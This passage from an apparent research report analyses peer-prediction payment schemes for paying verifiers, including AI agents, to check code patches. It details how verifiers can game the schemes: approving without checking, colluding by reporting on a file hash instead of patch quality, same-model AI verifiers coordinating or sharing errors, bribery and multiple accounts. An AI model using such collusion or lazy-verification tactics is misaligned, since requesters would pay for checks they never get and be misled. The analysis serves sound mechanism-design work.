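| "Good" (forecast 78%) | 0.953 | 0.386 |
| "Defect" (forecast 62%) | 0.852 | 0.621 |

A verifier that sees a defect expects a score of 0.763 if it reports the defect and 0.735 if it hides it. One that sees a good patch expects 0.831 if it reports honestly and 0.802 if it lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. However, a verifier that reports a defect scores higher when its peer reports a good patch, because even after a defect report the forecast gives "good" the higher probability.

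Miller and colleagues also show that verifiers can be paid for effort by multiplying all scores by a large enough number of tokens. Honest checking scores 0.8131 on average here, and approving everything without looking scores 0.8057 against an honest peer. For that gap to cover a check costing 5 tokens, the multiplier has to be about 680. The requester needn't pay hundreds of tokens per check, because subtracting the same amount from every payment leaves the incentives unchanged. If the contract subtracts 546 tokens, lazy approvers average zero and honest checkers average 5. Single payments then range from a gain of 100 tokens to a loss of 285, so verifiers would need to put up a deposit. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting such deposits in advance and scoring each report against several peers to make payments vary less.

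The method requires everyone to share the same beliefs about the work, and the contract must use those beliefs to set payments. With the table above, a verifier reports honestly only if it thinks the share of good patches lies between about 55% and 95%. If it believes 97% are good, then even after finding a defect it will expect its peer to report "good", so it expects to earn more by hiding the defect. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the shared beliefs from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular, because past ratings can calibrate the method only if people rated honestly without it, in which case it wasn't needed. Faltings writes that the method has never been used in practice, for much the same reason.

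It also fails to rule out lazy approval. If the peer always says "good", a verifier earns 0.953 by doing the same, which is more than the 0.813 it would average if both were honest, and it saves the cost of the check. A different scoring rule would not help. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for two agents, one task and two possible answers. In that setting, any rule that asks only for verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has a higher-paying equilibrium in which reports carry no information.

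This is because, when verdicts tend to coincide, honesty can be an equilibrium only if matching the peer pays best whatever the peer reports. The highest of the four possible payments is therefore one of the two for agreement. If both verifiers always give the answer that earns this payment, they receive it every time, while honest verifiers receive a weighted average of all four.

Miller and colleagues point out that with three or more raters, the scheme can fund each rater's payment out of another's, so the raters can't profit as a group from collusion. This removes the extra payment for lazy approval, but lazy verifiers would still save 5 tokens per patch compared with honest ones.

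The *Bayesian Truth Serum* (Prelec, 2004) can be used without knowing the shared beliefs. Each verifier gives a verdict and forecasts how the others will answer. Verifiers are rewarded for accurate forecasts and for verdicts that turn out to be more common than the panel forecast. On a bad patch, about 80% of a large honest panel would report a defect, although individual members would have forecast only 22% or 38%, so "defect" earns a high score. The guarantee assumes an unlimited number of reports on each patch, and every report costs 5 tokens. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with three verifiers, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) observe in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that verifiers get the highest possible reward in that version by all giving the same answer every time.

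### Subtracting agreement that takes no work

Verifiers who approve everything give matching verdicts even on unrelated patches. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to distinguish lazy agreement from informed agreement. In the simplest form of their rule, the contract pays two verifiers one unit each if their verdicts on the same patch match. It then compares one verifier's verdict on one patch with the other's verdict on a different patch, and deducts one unit from each verifier if those match.

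For example, suppose both verifiers report a defect in patch A, the first approves patch B, and the second rejects patch C. Each earns one unit because they agreed about the same patch and differed on unrelated ones. If the second had approved patch C, both would have earned nothing. The verifiers must not know in advance how the contract will use each patch or who their peer is.

Honest verifiers in the example agree on a shared patch 68% of the time. On unrelated patches, both say "good" with probability 0.74² and both say "defect" with probability 0.26², so they agree 61.52% of the time. Each earns the difference, 0.0648 units per patch. Two verifiers that always approve agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn 0. A verifier that always approves while its peer is honest also earns 0 (74% minus 74%), as does one that tosses a coin.

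The general formula shows what drives the payment. Let *p* be the share of good work and *a* the accuracy of a check.

1. Two honest verifiers agree about the same patch when both are right or both are wrong, with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*).
2. Each says "good" with probability *g* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). On unrelated patches they agree with probability *g*² + (1 − *g*)² = 1 − 2*g*(1 − *g*).
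3. The payment is the difference, 2[*g*(1 − *g*) − *a*(1 − *a*)].
4. Writing *g* as (1 − *a*) + *p*(2*a* − 1) and multiplying out gives *g*(1 − *g*) = *a*(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)².
5. The payment is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)².

With *p* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8 this is 2 × 0.09 × 0.36 = 0.0648. (The closed form that Dasgupta and Ghosh print leaves out the factor of 2, but the unsimplified expression earlier in the same proof gives 0.0648.)

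The three rules compare as follows, in units per patch before the cost of checking.

| Behaviour | Output agreement | Forecast scoring | Multi-task rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.813 | 0.0648 |
| One approves unseen, its peer is honest (pay of the lazy one) | 0.74 | 0.806 | 0 |
| Both approve unseen | 1 | 0.953 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium if the unit is large enough, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even when verifiers differ in ability. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, the last factor in the formula becomes (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1), so a verifier earns more when either it or its peer is more accurate.

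Lazy approval remains an equilibrium, however. If the peer approves everything, a verifier earns nothing on average whatever it reports, so a check wastes 5 tokens. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that this equilibrium essentially disappears if there is any chance that the peer is a trusted agent who reports honestly, but the unit must be larger when that chance is smaller. If one peer in ten is honest and the rest always approve, a check brings in a tenth as much, so the unit has to be about 770 tokens instead of 77. Once everyone is honest, a unit of 770 pays each verifier 50 tokens for a check that costs 5.

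### The price of rare defects

Honest verifiers recover the cost of a check only if the unit is at least 5/0.0648, or about 77 tokens. If defects fall from 10% of patches to 1%, the payment drops to 0.0071 units and the required unit rises to about 700 tokens. Less accurate checks also raise the required unit.

| Share of defective patches | Checks 70% accurate | Checks 80% accurate | Checks 90% accurate |
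|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 174 tokens | 77 tokens | 43 tokens |
| 5% | 329 | 146 | 82 |
| 1% | 1,578 | 701 | 395 |
| 0.1% | 15,641 | 6,951 | 3,910 |

The average payment is still 5 tokens per check in every cell, but the amount that changes hands on each comparison grows. With 10% defects, an honest verifier gains 77 tokens on 26% of patches, loses 77 on 20%, and gets nothing on the rest. With 1% defects, it gains 701 tokens on 22.2% of patches and loses 701 on 21.5%. If comparisons are independent, the verifier would have to review about 430 patches with 10% defects, or about 34,000 with 1% defects, to be 98% sure that its total payment is above zero.

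Either the requester or the verifiers must carry that risk. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one unit to every payment keeps payments from going negative. In the first case, the requester would then pay each verifier 82 tokens per patch instead of 5, and a verifier that approves everything unseen would collect 77. Taking the losses from a stake posted by each verifier is far cheaper for the requester, but at a 1% defect rate the stake would have to cover long runs of 701-token losses, which small operators may be unable to afford.

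This is the verifier's dilemma in another form. As a scheme deters more bad work, two honest verifiers have less to agree on beyond "good", and the payment for checking tends to zero as defects disappear. Dasgupta and Ghosh can set a large enough unit of payment only by assuming that the share of defects stays above a known minimum, which planted errors could guarantee.

### Grades instead of yes or no

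Many reviews use a scale. Suppose verifiers grade patches as poor, fair or good, and their grades combine as follows.

| | Second says poor | Second says fair | Second says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says poor | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| First says fair | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| First says good | 2% | 8% | 40% |

If the contract applies the multi-task rule and counts only exact matches, honest verifiers earn 0.26 units per patch. They can earn 0.30 by agreeing to say "poor" whenever they think a patch is poor or fair, although their reports then no longer distinguish poor patches from fair ones.

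Shnayder and colleagues traced this to a matrix they call Delta. Each entry is the probability that two verifiers give a certain pair of answers, minus the probability of that pair if their answers were unrelated. "Poor" and "fair" occur together on 8% of patches in each order, and would do so on 6% (0.2 × 0.3) if the grades were unrelated, so that entry is +0.02. Exact matching is safe only if every entry for two different answers is negative. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

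Their *Correlated Agreement* mechanism pays one unit when two answers on the same task have a positive entry, even if the answers differ, and deducts one unit when the answers on two unrelated tasks have one. In the example, "poor" and "fair" now count as a match. Honest verifiers earn the sum of all positive entries, 0.30, and no other pair of strategies can earn more, because at best it would collect those same entries. With only two possible answers, as in the good-or-defect example, the mechanism is identical to Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

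Shnayder and colleagues call the guarantee *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which someone reports without looking pays strictly less. The second part holds because each row and each column of the matrix adds up to zero. A verifier whose reports don't depend on what it saw is paid a multiple of those sums, so it earns nothing.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than *strong truthfulness*, under which honesty also beats every other informed strategy except a shared relabelling of the answers. In the example, verifiers who merge "poor" and "fair" earn 0.30, the same as honest ones, so a requester who needs to distinguish poor patches from fair ones has to hope that verifiers report honestly even though it pays no more.

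The contract needs a list of the positive entries, but not their sizes. With enough tasks, it can estimate this list from the reports themselves, but the guarantee is then only approximate. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on this mechanism to reward participants in federated learning, where many parties train one model together.

All of these multi-task rules assume that each verifier applies the same strategy to every task, and that tasks look alike to verifiers until they check them. Faltings considers the same-strategy assumption reasonable for algorithms such as sensors, but not for people writing reviews. An AI agent that runs one model with one fixed prompt is more like a sensor. The assumption that tasks look alike is harder to defend for patches, because they differ in length, author and style, and verifiers could coordinate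 on these cues instead of checking.

### Paying for shared information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a more general reason why these rules work. It proposes paying each agent the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. This measure must satisfy the *data-processing inequality*, meaning that nobody can increase the information in a signal by altering it after receiving it. A verifier that invents, hides or randomizes findings can therefore only weaken the link between its reports and its peer's, which reduces its pay.

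In the good-or-defect example, two honest verifiers share about 0.019 bits of information per patch. This falls to 0.008 bits if one of them approves half of the defects it finds, and to zero if it approves everything. Other measures also satisfy the inequality, including half the sum of the absolute entries in the Delta matrix. Here that equals 0.0648, which is exactly the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Kong and Schoenebeck show that the 2005 method and the Bayesian Truth Serum fit the same framework.

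With very many tasks, their mechanisms are *dominantly truthful*, which means that honest reporting maximizes a verifier's expected payment whatever the others do. For one family of measures, they also prove that no agent's expected payment rises when an honest agent becomes dishonest. The contract needs no prior knowledge of the work.

The drawback is that these mechanisms need many tasks. Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high, because unrelated reports match in some pattern by chance. With 37 shared patches, two verifiers who toss coins would appear to share about 0.019 bits on average, as much as honest checking actually produces in the example. Faltings concludes that these mechanisms are interesting mainly for their elegant theory, because there is no usable analysis of finite samples.

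Yuqing Kong's *determinant mechanism*, introduced in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), addresses this problem. It uses a measure that a contract can estimate without bias from a few tasks. It needs only two verifiers and twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so a yes-or-no review needs four patches and a five-point scale needs ten.

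*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the simplest yes-or-no version. The contract splits the four patches into two pairs. For each pair, it counts each combination of the verifiers' verdicts in a two-by-two table and computes the table's determinant. This is the product of the two counts for matching verdicts minus the product of the two counts for conflicting ones. The determinant is 1 if the verifiers agreed on both patches, approving one and rejecting the other; −1 if each approved one patch and rejected the other but they disagreed about which; and 0 if either verifier gave both patches the same verdict. The payment is the product of the two determinants.

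The determinant rule makes honesty dominant by multiplying two determinants. If the peer inverts every verdict, an honest verifier would lose money on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and would do better to invert its own verdicts too. Under the determinant rule, both determinants become negative, so their product stays positive and honesty remains the best choice.

This protection is expensive. For honest verifiers, each determinant averages 0.0648, so the payment for four patches averages 0.0648², or 0.0042 units. To cover four checks at 5 tokens each, the unit must be worth about 4,800 tokens. An honest verifier would win that amount on 1.6% of batches, lose it on 1.2%, and get nothing on the rest. At 1% defects, the unit rises to about 394,000 tokens, because the payment multiplies two determinants and each shrinks as defects become rarer.

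Dominance is also a weaker guarantee than the word suggests. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) uses a definition that requires honest reporting to be strictly better than uninformative reporting only when the other participants are honest. If a verifier's peer always approves, both determinants are zero whatever the verifier does, so the verifier does best by saving the effort of checking.

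The analysis of the determinant mechanism, like that of the earlier rules, assumes that verifiers treat every task in the same way. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) considers verifiers who choose their reports for the whole batch together. Honesty is then still an equilibrium, but it is no longer dominant, and the guarantee of informed truthfulness fails. For example, suppose two verifiers receive the four patches in the same order, and the contract pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If both approve the first and third patches and reject the others, both determinants are 1, and they collect the full unit every time without checking anything. Shuffling the patches separately for each verifier would defeat this plan, provided they cannot recognize the patches some other way.

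None of these mechanisms can distinguish honest verifiers from a group that has swapped the labels and calls every good patch defective. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful rule can pay strictly more for honest reports than for relabelled ones without some prior knowledge of the work. Liu and colleagues show that it is enough to know whether more or less than half of the work is good. If most patches are known to be good but 74% of reports are "defect", the labels are probably reversed.

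### Whether agents learn to be honest

The proofs identify equilibria but don't explain how agents would reach them. An operator might try different settings for its verifier and keep those that earn more. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied this kind of learning in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, with two agents who review one task after another under Correlated Agreement. In each round, an agent reports its finding honestly, reports the opposite, or says "good" or "defect" regardless of what it found. It earns one unit if its report matches its peer's report on the current task and loses one if it matches the peer's report on the previous task.

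Feng and colleagues began with *no-regret* learning, which requires only that an agent's long-run average earnings be about as high as they would have been with the best single strategy. This requirement is too weak, because they prove that for any mechanism that uses a limited number of recent rounds, two agents can satisfy it while following a schedule of reports that ignores their findings.

They then considered agents whose choices depend only on how much each strategy would have earned so far, and who almost always use a strategy once it is far enough ahead. This family includes algorithms such as multiplicative weights, in which the probability of choosing a strategy grows exponentially with its accumulated reward. Two such agents are certain to converge, either to both reporting honestly or to both inverting. Once honesty has built up a lead for both agents, each uses it more, which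 raises the other's reward for honesty. In simulations, agents also became honest with an algorithm outside this family, which usually picks the best strategy so far and occasionally a random one.

The theorem assumes that each way of agreeing is more likely than each way of disagreeing. The patch example violates this, since both verifiers see a defect in 10% of cases, while each kind of disagreement occurs in 16%. In this two-verdict setting, the condition requires defects to be more common than checking errors. If checks are 80% accurate, more than 20% of patches would have to be bad. If only 10% of patches are bad, checks would have to be more than 90% accurate. The proof doesn't cover cases outside these limits, though agents might still converge to honesty there.

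Agents in the model also get their findings for free, so it shows that they can learn to report honestly after checking, but not that they will learn to check. The 5-token cost of checking could change the outcome. With a unit of 154 tokens, twice the break-even level, a check pays for itself only if at least half of the peers are honest, assuming the rest approve without checking. Agents who start by trying all four strategies equally often would at first lose 5 tokens on each check, because honest and inverting peers would cancel out and checking would earn nothing. They might well stop checking before honest peers outnumbered inverting ones by enough to make it worthwhile.

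## Theory: collusion, bribes and rare errors

Comparison payments reward two verifiers for having the same information about a patch, whether or not that information concerns its quality. If the verifiers can coordinate on something easier to find out than quality, they can skip the checking and still earn more than honest verifiers.

### Agreeing on something cheaper than quality

Anyone can compute a file's hash with almost no effort, and the hash is unrelated to whether the patch works. Suppose two verifiers both report "defect" whenever the hash is even and "good" whenever it is odd. Their reports match every time they review the same patch and half the time when they review different patches, so Correlated Agreement pays each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units per patch. In the running example, where 90% of patches are good and checks are 80% accurate, an honest verifier earns 0.0648 units.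 At 77 tokens per unit, each colluder earns about 39 tokens per patch, while an honest verifier earns about 5, which only covers the cost of a check.

This plan is also an equilibrium, because a verifier who checks honestly while the other follows the hash earns nothing on average and still pays for the check. The determinant mechanism doesn't prevent this collusion either. Each determinant is 1 when one hash in the pair is even and the other odd, which happens half the time. Both determinants are therefore 1 in a quarter of the four-patch batches, and the colluders collect the full unit on those. With a unit of 4,800 tokens, they average 1,200 tokens per batch, compared with 20 for honest verifiers. Shuffling the patches doesn't help, because each patch's hash stays the same in any order.

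The requester might notice that verifiers are rejecting half of all patches. But if the colluders reject only patches whose hash is divisible by four, they reject 25%, close to the honest rate of 26%, and still earn 0.375 units. They could also use the hash to simulate each patch's quality, then add random mistakes, so that their reports have exactly the same statistics as honest ones. No test of the reports alone could then expose them. They would earn no more than honest verifiers but would avoid the work of checking.

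*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves a general version of this for payment rules that don't require advance knowledge of how participants' findings relate, which include nearly all peer prediction rules. For any such rule, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting an easily observed cue than by doing the work. In the paper's main example, students grading each other's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

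The proof uses a cue that has the same statistical pattern across participants as honest findings. Payment depends only on the reports, so participants who report the cue earn as much as those who report honest findings, and they save the effort that honest findings require. Earlier proofs that honesty pays best avoid this problem by assuming that participants can learn only one thing about each item.

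### A few trusted checks

A requester can usually get a reliable verdict on some of the work, as a teacher can have assistants mark some of the essays. Gao and colleagues compare two payment schemes that use such verdicts. Both score a verifier against the reliable verdict on a random sample of items. On the remaining items, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount whatever the verifier reports.

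Suppose the requester obtains a flawless verdict on 10% of patches, scores verifiers against it with the multi-task rule, and pays a flat rate on the other 90%. An honest verifier earns 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.108 units per audited patch, and one that follows the hash earns nothing. Honest checking then covers its cost if the unit is worth at least 5/(0.1 × 0.108), or about 463 tokens. This holds whatever other verifiers do, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

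If the requester replaces the flat pay with Correlated Agreement and keeps the same unit, colluders who follow the hash earn 0.5 units each on the unaudited patches, while honest verifiers earn 0.0648. The requester would have to audit about 82% of patches before verifiers earned more when all were honest than when all followed the hash. A smaller unit for the peer comparisons would reduce this share, but never below the 10% that is enough with flat pay.

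Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the same ordering holds for every peer prediction rule of this general type that they knew of. Peer prediction pays a verifier to be lazy when everyone else is, so the audits have to outweigh that incentive. With flat pay, a verifier's incentives depend only on the audits.

Their analysis assumes that rewards cost the organiser nothing, like grades or virtual points, but tokens do have a cost. A verifier that can lose 463 tokens on one audited patch also needs a deposit. If an audit costs 50 tokens, auditing one patch in ten adds an average of 5 tokens to the cost of each patch. Planted errors are still useful when defects are rare, because the unit has to be about 4,200 tokens if only 1% of patches are defective.

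A hierarchy can also extend the effect of trusted verdicts to graders whom teachers don't check. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others in which teachers check only the top layer of student graders, and each layer serves as the reference for the one below. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough reason to be honest and all students know which layer they are in.

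### Verifiers built on the same model

Students would have to settle on grading by essay length, but AI agents that run the same model with similar prompts might coordinate without any contact, because a quick skim of a patch gives them all the same first impression. The theorem requires only a shared cue that takes little effort to observe, so it also applies to AI verifiers, although Gao and colleagues don't discuss them.

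Shared errors distort rewards even when every verifier checks carefully. Suppose two verifiers run copies of a popular model that is right 80% of the time, and the copies always make the same mistakes. They agree on every shared patch, so the multi-task rule pays them 0.385 units, about six times what two verifiers with independent errors earn. A verifier with 95% accuracy and independent errors would earn only 0.097 units when paired with one of these copies, so its operator would earn about four times as much by switching to the popular model.

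Real models fall between these extremes, but Kim and colleagues measured a 60% overlap in wrong answers, so the effect could be large. Audits correct it only if the trusted verdict comes from a source that doesn't share the errors. A requester who audits with the same model as the verifiers rewards them for repeating its mistakes.

### Bribes that may never have to be paid

An outsider can also pay verifiers to lie. Suppose nine verifiers vote on a patch, and everyone who votes with the majority gets 10 tokens. Honest voting is an equilibrium, because a verifier that expects the others to vote honestly does best by voting honestly too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to break this equilibrium and credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

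In the patch example, the contributor submits a fake patch and sets up a contract that promises 11 tokens to every verifier that votes "good", but only if the majority votes "defect". The 11 tokens are the normal reward, *P*, plus a small extra, epsilon.

| | Vote "defect" (the truth) | Vote "good", no bribe | Vote "good", with the bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "defect" | 10 | 0 | 11 |
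| Most others vote "good" | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "good" pays more in both rows. If every verifier acts on this, the majority votes "good", the scheme pays the verifiers, and the contributor collects 100 tokens for a fake patch without owing any bribes. Verifiers don't have to believe that the attack will work, because the bribe compensates them if it fails. To make the promise credible, the contributor needs to lock up only 44 tokens, because at most four of the nine verifiers can be outvoted and owed a bribe.

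The contract cannot detect the attack by counting votes. As a later post from the Ethereum Foundation (2015) points out, an 80–20 split looks the same whether the 20% or the 80% are lying.

Buterin considers several defences. One, from Paul Sztorc, requires voters to post large deposits and takes more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. If a minority voter can lose 300 tokens, the bribe has to exceed 310, and the contributor must lock up more than 1,240 tokens. This rules out attackers with little capital, but a successful attack still costs nothing. In another, the next round of voters decides who earned a reward in the current one. An attacker may not need to control every later round, because voters who expect it to buy one distant round have reason to cooperate in all the rounds before it. Voters could also split their votes 51 to 49, so that the truth wins narrowly and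 the minority collects the bribes, but each individual would do better by always voting for the bribed side.

Someone on the losing side might offer a counter-bribe. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that this makes the attack risky, because the winning briber pays nothing but the loser may owe bribes to nearly half the voters. Some voters will also vote honestly regardless of the bribe or never hear of it. This protection depends on someone with money at stake watching the vote, which is plausible for a large financial contract but less so for a 100-token patch.

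Adding verifiers doesn't necessarily make bribery more expensive. Newman shows this for bribes to blockchain miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. When many small miners share control, each one's decision barely affects whether the attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others, so a small bribe is enough to persuade each miner to join.

Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness but has survived, perhaps because it has enough altruistic participants to deter attackers. His argument therefore shows that honest voting is a fragile equilibrium, but not that every vote will fail.

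### When verifiers have a stake in the outcome

Some verifiers gain from a particular verdict even when nobody bribes them. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) considers customers who report whether a web service was slow. Each customer's refund is a fixed amount *R* times the share of customers who report slow service, so all customers gain by reporting slow service, even if their own service was not slow.

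The proposed remedy adds a side payment that depends on how a customer's report compares with a random peer's. Matching on a rare answer pays more than matching on a common one. A single lie among *n* reports raises the liar's refund by only *R*/*n*, so the side payment has to outweigh just that amount. Honesty is an equilibrium if the unit of payment exceeds *R*/(*n*δ), where δ measures how strongly customers' own observations change what they expect their peers to have seen.

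Suppose a contributor offers each of 40 verifiers 100 tokens times the share of them that approve a patch. A verifier that hides a defect raises that share by 1/40 and so gains 2.5 tokens. With the running example's accuracies, δ is about 0.65, so a unit of about 4 tokens is enough to keep reports honest if the verifiers already know what a check would show. To cover the 5-token cost of checking, the unit would have to be about 30 tokens.

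Goel and colleagues also show that universal lying remains an equilibrium and pays everyone more than honesty does. No payment rule can reverse this without costing the platform more than the full refunds would. If verifiers believe that some of their peers will be honest regardless of the payment, a larger unit can eliminate the lying equilibrium. With one honest peer in ten, the unit in the patch example has to rise only from 3.9 to 5.1 tokens. But the first verifier to stop lying and report a defect would then usually lose about 5 tokens, and would win about 190 only 4% of the time.

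The remedy is less useful against a P + epsilon attack. It is cheap only because one report has a small effect on the reporter's own refund, whereas the P + epsilon contract promises each liar the full 11 tokens. Side payments would have to outweigh that promise, and the attacker can raise it. Goel and colleagues leave open the case where the refund depends on whether reports cross a threshold, as it would in a majority vote.

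### Many accounts with one owner

An attacker may not need to bribe anyone if it can open more accounts. Suppose 20 honest verifiers have one account each and the contract picks three accounts at random to judge each patch. A contributor that opens 80 accounts would control a majority of the panel about 90% of the time. Someone who isn't trying to pass fakes can also profit from extra accounts, by checking a patch once at a cost of 5 tokens, then submitting the verdict from ten accounts and collecting ten fees. Comparison payments make this worse, because the ten accounts always agree.

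When accounts are weighted by stake, extra accounts alone give no advantage. If an account's chance of selection and its pay are both proportional to its stake, an owner with 1,000 tokens has the same influence through one account as through a hundred. The weights have to be exactly proportional. If a designer uses the square root of stake to limit large holders, an owner with 900 tokens gets a weight of 30 through one account, but a total of 90 through nine accounts with 100 tokens each. A cap on each account's weight also rewards owners for splitting their stake.

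Weighting by stake gives more power to wealthier owners rather than more accurate ones. An owner with a third of the stake controls a majority on about 26% of three-seat panels, and an owner with half the stake controls a majority on 50%. An owner with several accounts can still check the work once and submit the same verdict from all of them.

Stake also deters misconduct only while its owner can lose it. In early work on stake-based voting, researchers found that small bribes could defeat any design without deposits (Ethereum Foundation, 2016). The attacker pays coin holders to move their coins to new addresses and hand over the keys to the old ones. The attacker can then use the old keys to sign votes on an alternative version of the network's history, and the holders have nothing to lose because they have already moved their coins.

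### When the contributor shapes the evidence

A contributor may also be able to influence what honest verifiers see. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that pay participants for physical services such as bandwidth. In its model, a *source* has information that the network needs, and *observers* receive signals that the source can distort.

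For example, a server claims a position along a road, and observers estimate its distance from how quickly it responds. The server can delay its responses to seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer. If the observers are at kilometres 0 and 100, a server at kilometre 30 cannot pretend to be at 40, because it would have to seem closer to the observer at 100. A server at kilometre 120 can pretend to be at 150, because it only has to seem farther from both observers.

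The required condition, which Milionis and colleagues call *source identifiability*, is that no two truths can produce the same pattern of signals, even after manipulation. If the condition fails, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than lying for the source. If it holds, and each observer's signal is informative about the others', the paper's mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium. It pays observers for forecasting one another's signals, and pays the source when its account fits what they report. On a map, the condition requires observers to surround every place where the source might be.

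By the same logic, if a contributor can make a fake patch that gives every verifier the same findings as a genuine one, no payment rule will separate the two. The requester needs a different kind of check, such as a test that the contributor cannot foresee.

Milionis and colleagues claim that honesty becomes the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one observer is unconditionally honest. Their proof seems incomplete because it compares what observers earn when everyone lies with what they earn when everyone is honest, but an observer deciding whether to stop lying has to consider what it would earn if it alone became honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a small chance of meeting an honest peer is enough only if the payments are large.

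Their result on collusion is more discouraging, because a mechanism can succeed only if the observers who don't work for the source could identify the truth on their own. In the road example, a server that secretly runs the observer at kilometre 100 faces only one independent observer and can again pretend to be farther away. Designers of an open network don't know which observers belong to the source, so Milionis and colleagues conclude that they must address self-dealing by other means, such as restricting who can join or relying on trusted parties.

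### A payment table built on planted marks

*It Takes Two*, by Zhao and colleagues, combines comparison payments with planted marks, or flags, to keep the payments from shrinking when bad work is rare.

1. The system flags some contributions at a publicly known rate. Each contribution is therefore honest, flagged (possibly with one of several kinds of flag) or dishonest.
2. Each verifier can check the contribution, but its observation is noisy. Honest work always looks honest. A verifier may miss a flag or fail to recognise dishonest work, with known probabilities.
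3. Each verifier submits a sealed report that names one of the types.
4. The contract looks up each pair of reports in a payment table. If there are more than two verifiers, each receives the average of its payments against all the others.

The designer fills in the table by solving a linear program, which makes the largest payment as small as possible under conditions that involve only weighted sums of the payments. These conditions require the table to have three properties, each with a safety margin δ, assuming the other verifiers are honest.

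- *Unique truthfulness*: a verifier that checks and then misreports loses at least δ on average, after the cost of checking.
- *Participation*: a verifier that checks and reports honestly gains at least δ on average, after the cost of checking.
- *No pay for uninformed reports*: a verifier that reports without checking loses at least δ on average, whatever it reports.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a suitable table exists for any margin in this setting. In an example based on their scheme for verifying model training, half of all stages carry one of two equally common flags. Each verifier re-runs a random half of the stages, so it finds any given flag half the time. Re-running a stage costs 1. Identifying a flag or a dishonest stage takes a second run, which brings the cost to 2. The average cost behind an "honest" report is only 1/3, because it includes the stages the verifier skips. With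 a margin of 0.2, the payments are as follows.

| Verifier reports | Peer reports honest | Peer reports flag 1 | Peer reports flag 2 | Peer reports dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| Flag 1 | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| Flag 2 | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| Dishonest | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

A verifier that follows the procedure and finds nothing wrong expects its peer to report "honest" with probability 5/6 and each flag with probability 1/12. An "honest" report then earns 0.55 on average, or 0.22 after costs. A verifier that hasn't checked expects "honest" from its peer with probability only 3/4, so the same report loses 0.22 on average. Other reports made without checking lose between 0.20 and 0.90.

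These figures assume that no contributor cheats. In the example, the three properties still hold if fewer than 4.5% of contributions are dishonest. The general theorem on inaccurate estimates is very conservative by comparison and would guarantee them only up to about 0.08%.

If re-running a stage costs 5 tokens, payments range from a loss of 36 tokens to a gain of 37, far less than the 77-token unit that the multi-task rule requires in the patch example. The payments can be this small because flags are so common. Frequent flags are affordable in model training, where flagged work remains usable, but making half of all patches deliberate fakes would be much more expensive.

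### How much collusion the margin can absorb

The margin also protects honest verifiers from a few rogue peers. If *N* is the largest payment in the table, one rogue among *n* verifiers can change another's average payment by at most 2*N*/(*n* − 1). All three properties therefore hold with up to δ(*n* − 1)/2*N* rogue verifiers. The margin also allows for small errors in the assumed rates of flags and cheating, which affect expected payments in the same way as a few rogue verifiers.

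In the worked example, the tolerance is 0.2/14.8, or about 1.4% of a verifier's peers, so the theorem covers a single rogue verifier only on a panel of at least 75. Direct calculation from the payment table gives a minimum panel size of 39. A larger margin requires larger payments, and with these flag rates the theorem covers at most about 2.6% of peers. On a panel of five, one verifier that always reports "dishonest" breaks the scheme. A second verifier that also reports "dishonest" every time, without checking, earns about 1.7 per stage, six times the average profit from honest checking.

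The guarantee also assumes that colluders don't share what they find. If they do, one can check and the rest can copy its report. Zhao and colleagues prove that when a pairwise payment table favours agreement, as this one does, a group that shares its findings does at least as well when all its members give the same report, even if they saw different things. They consider this fairly harmless, because at least one member has done the work. But the requester pays for several opinions and gets only one, and the extra votes can decide the outcome.

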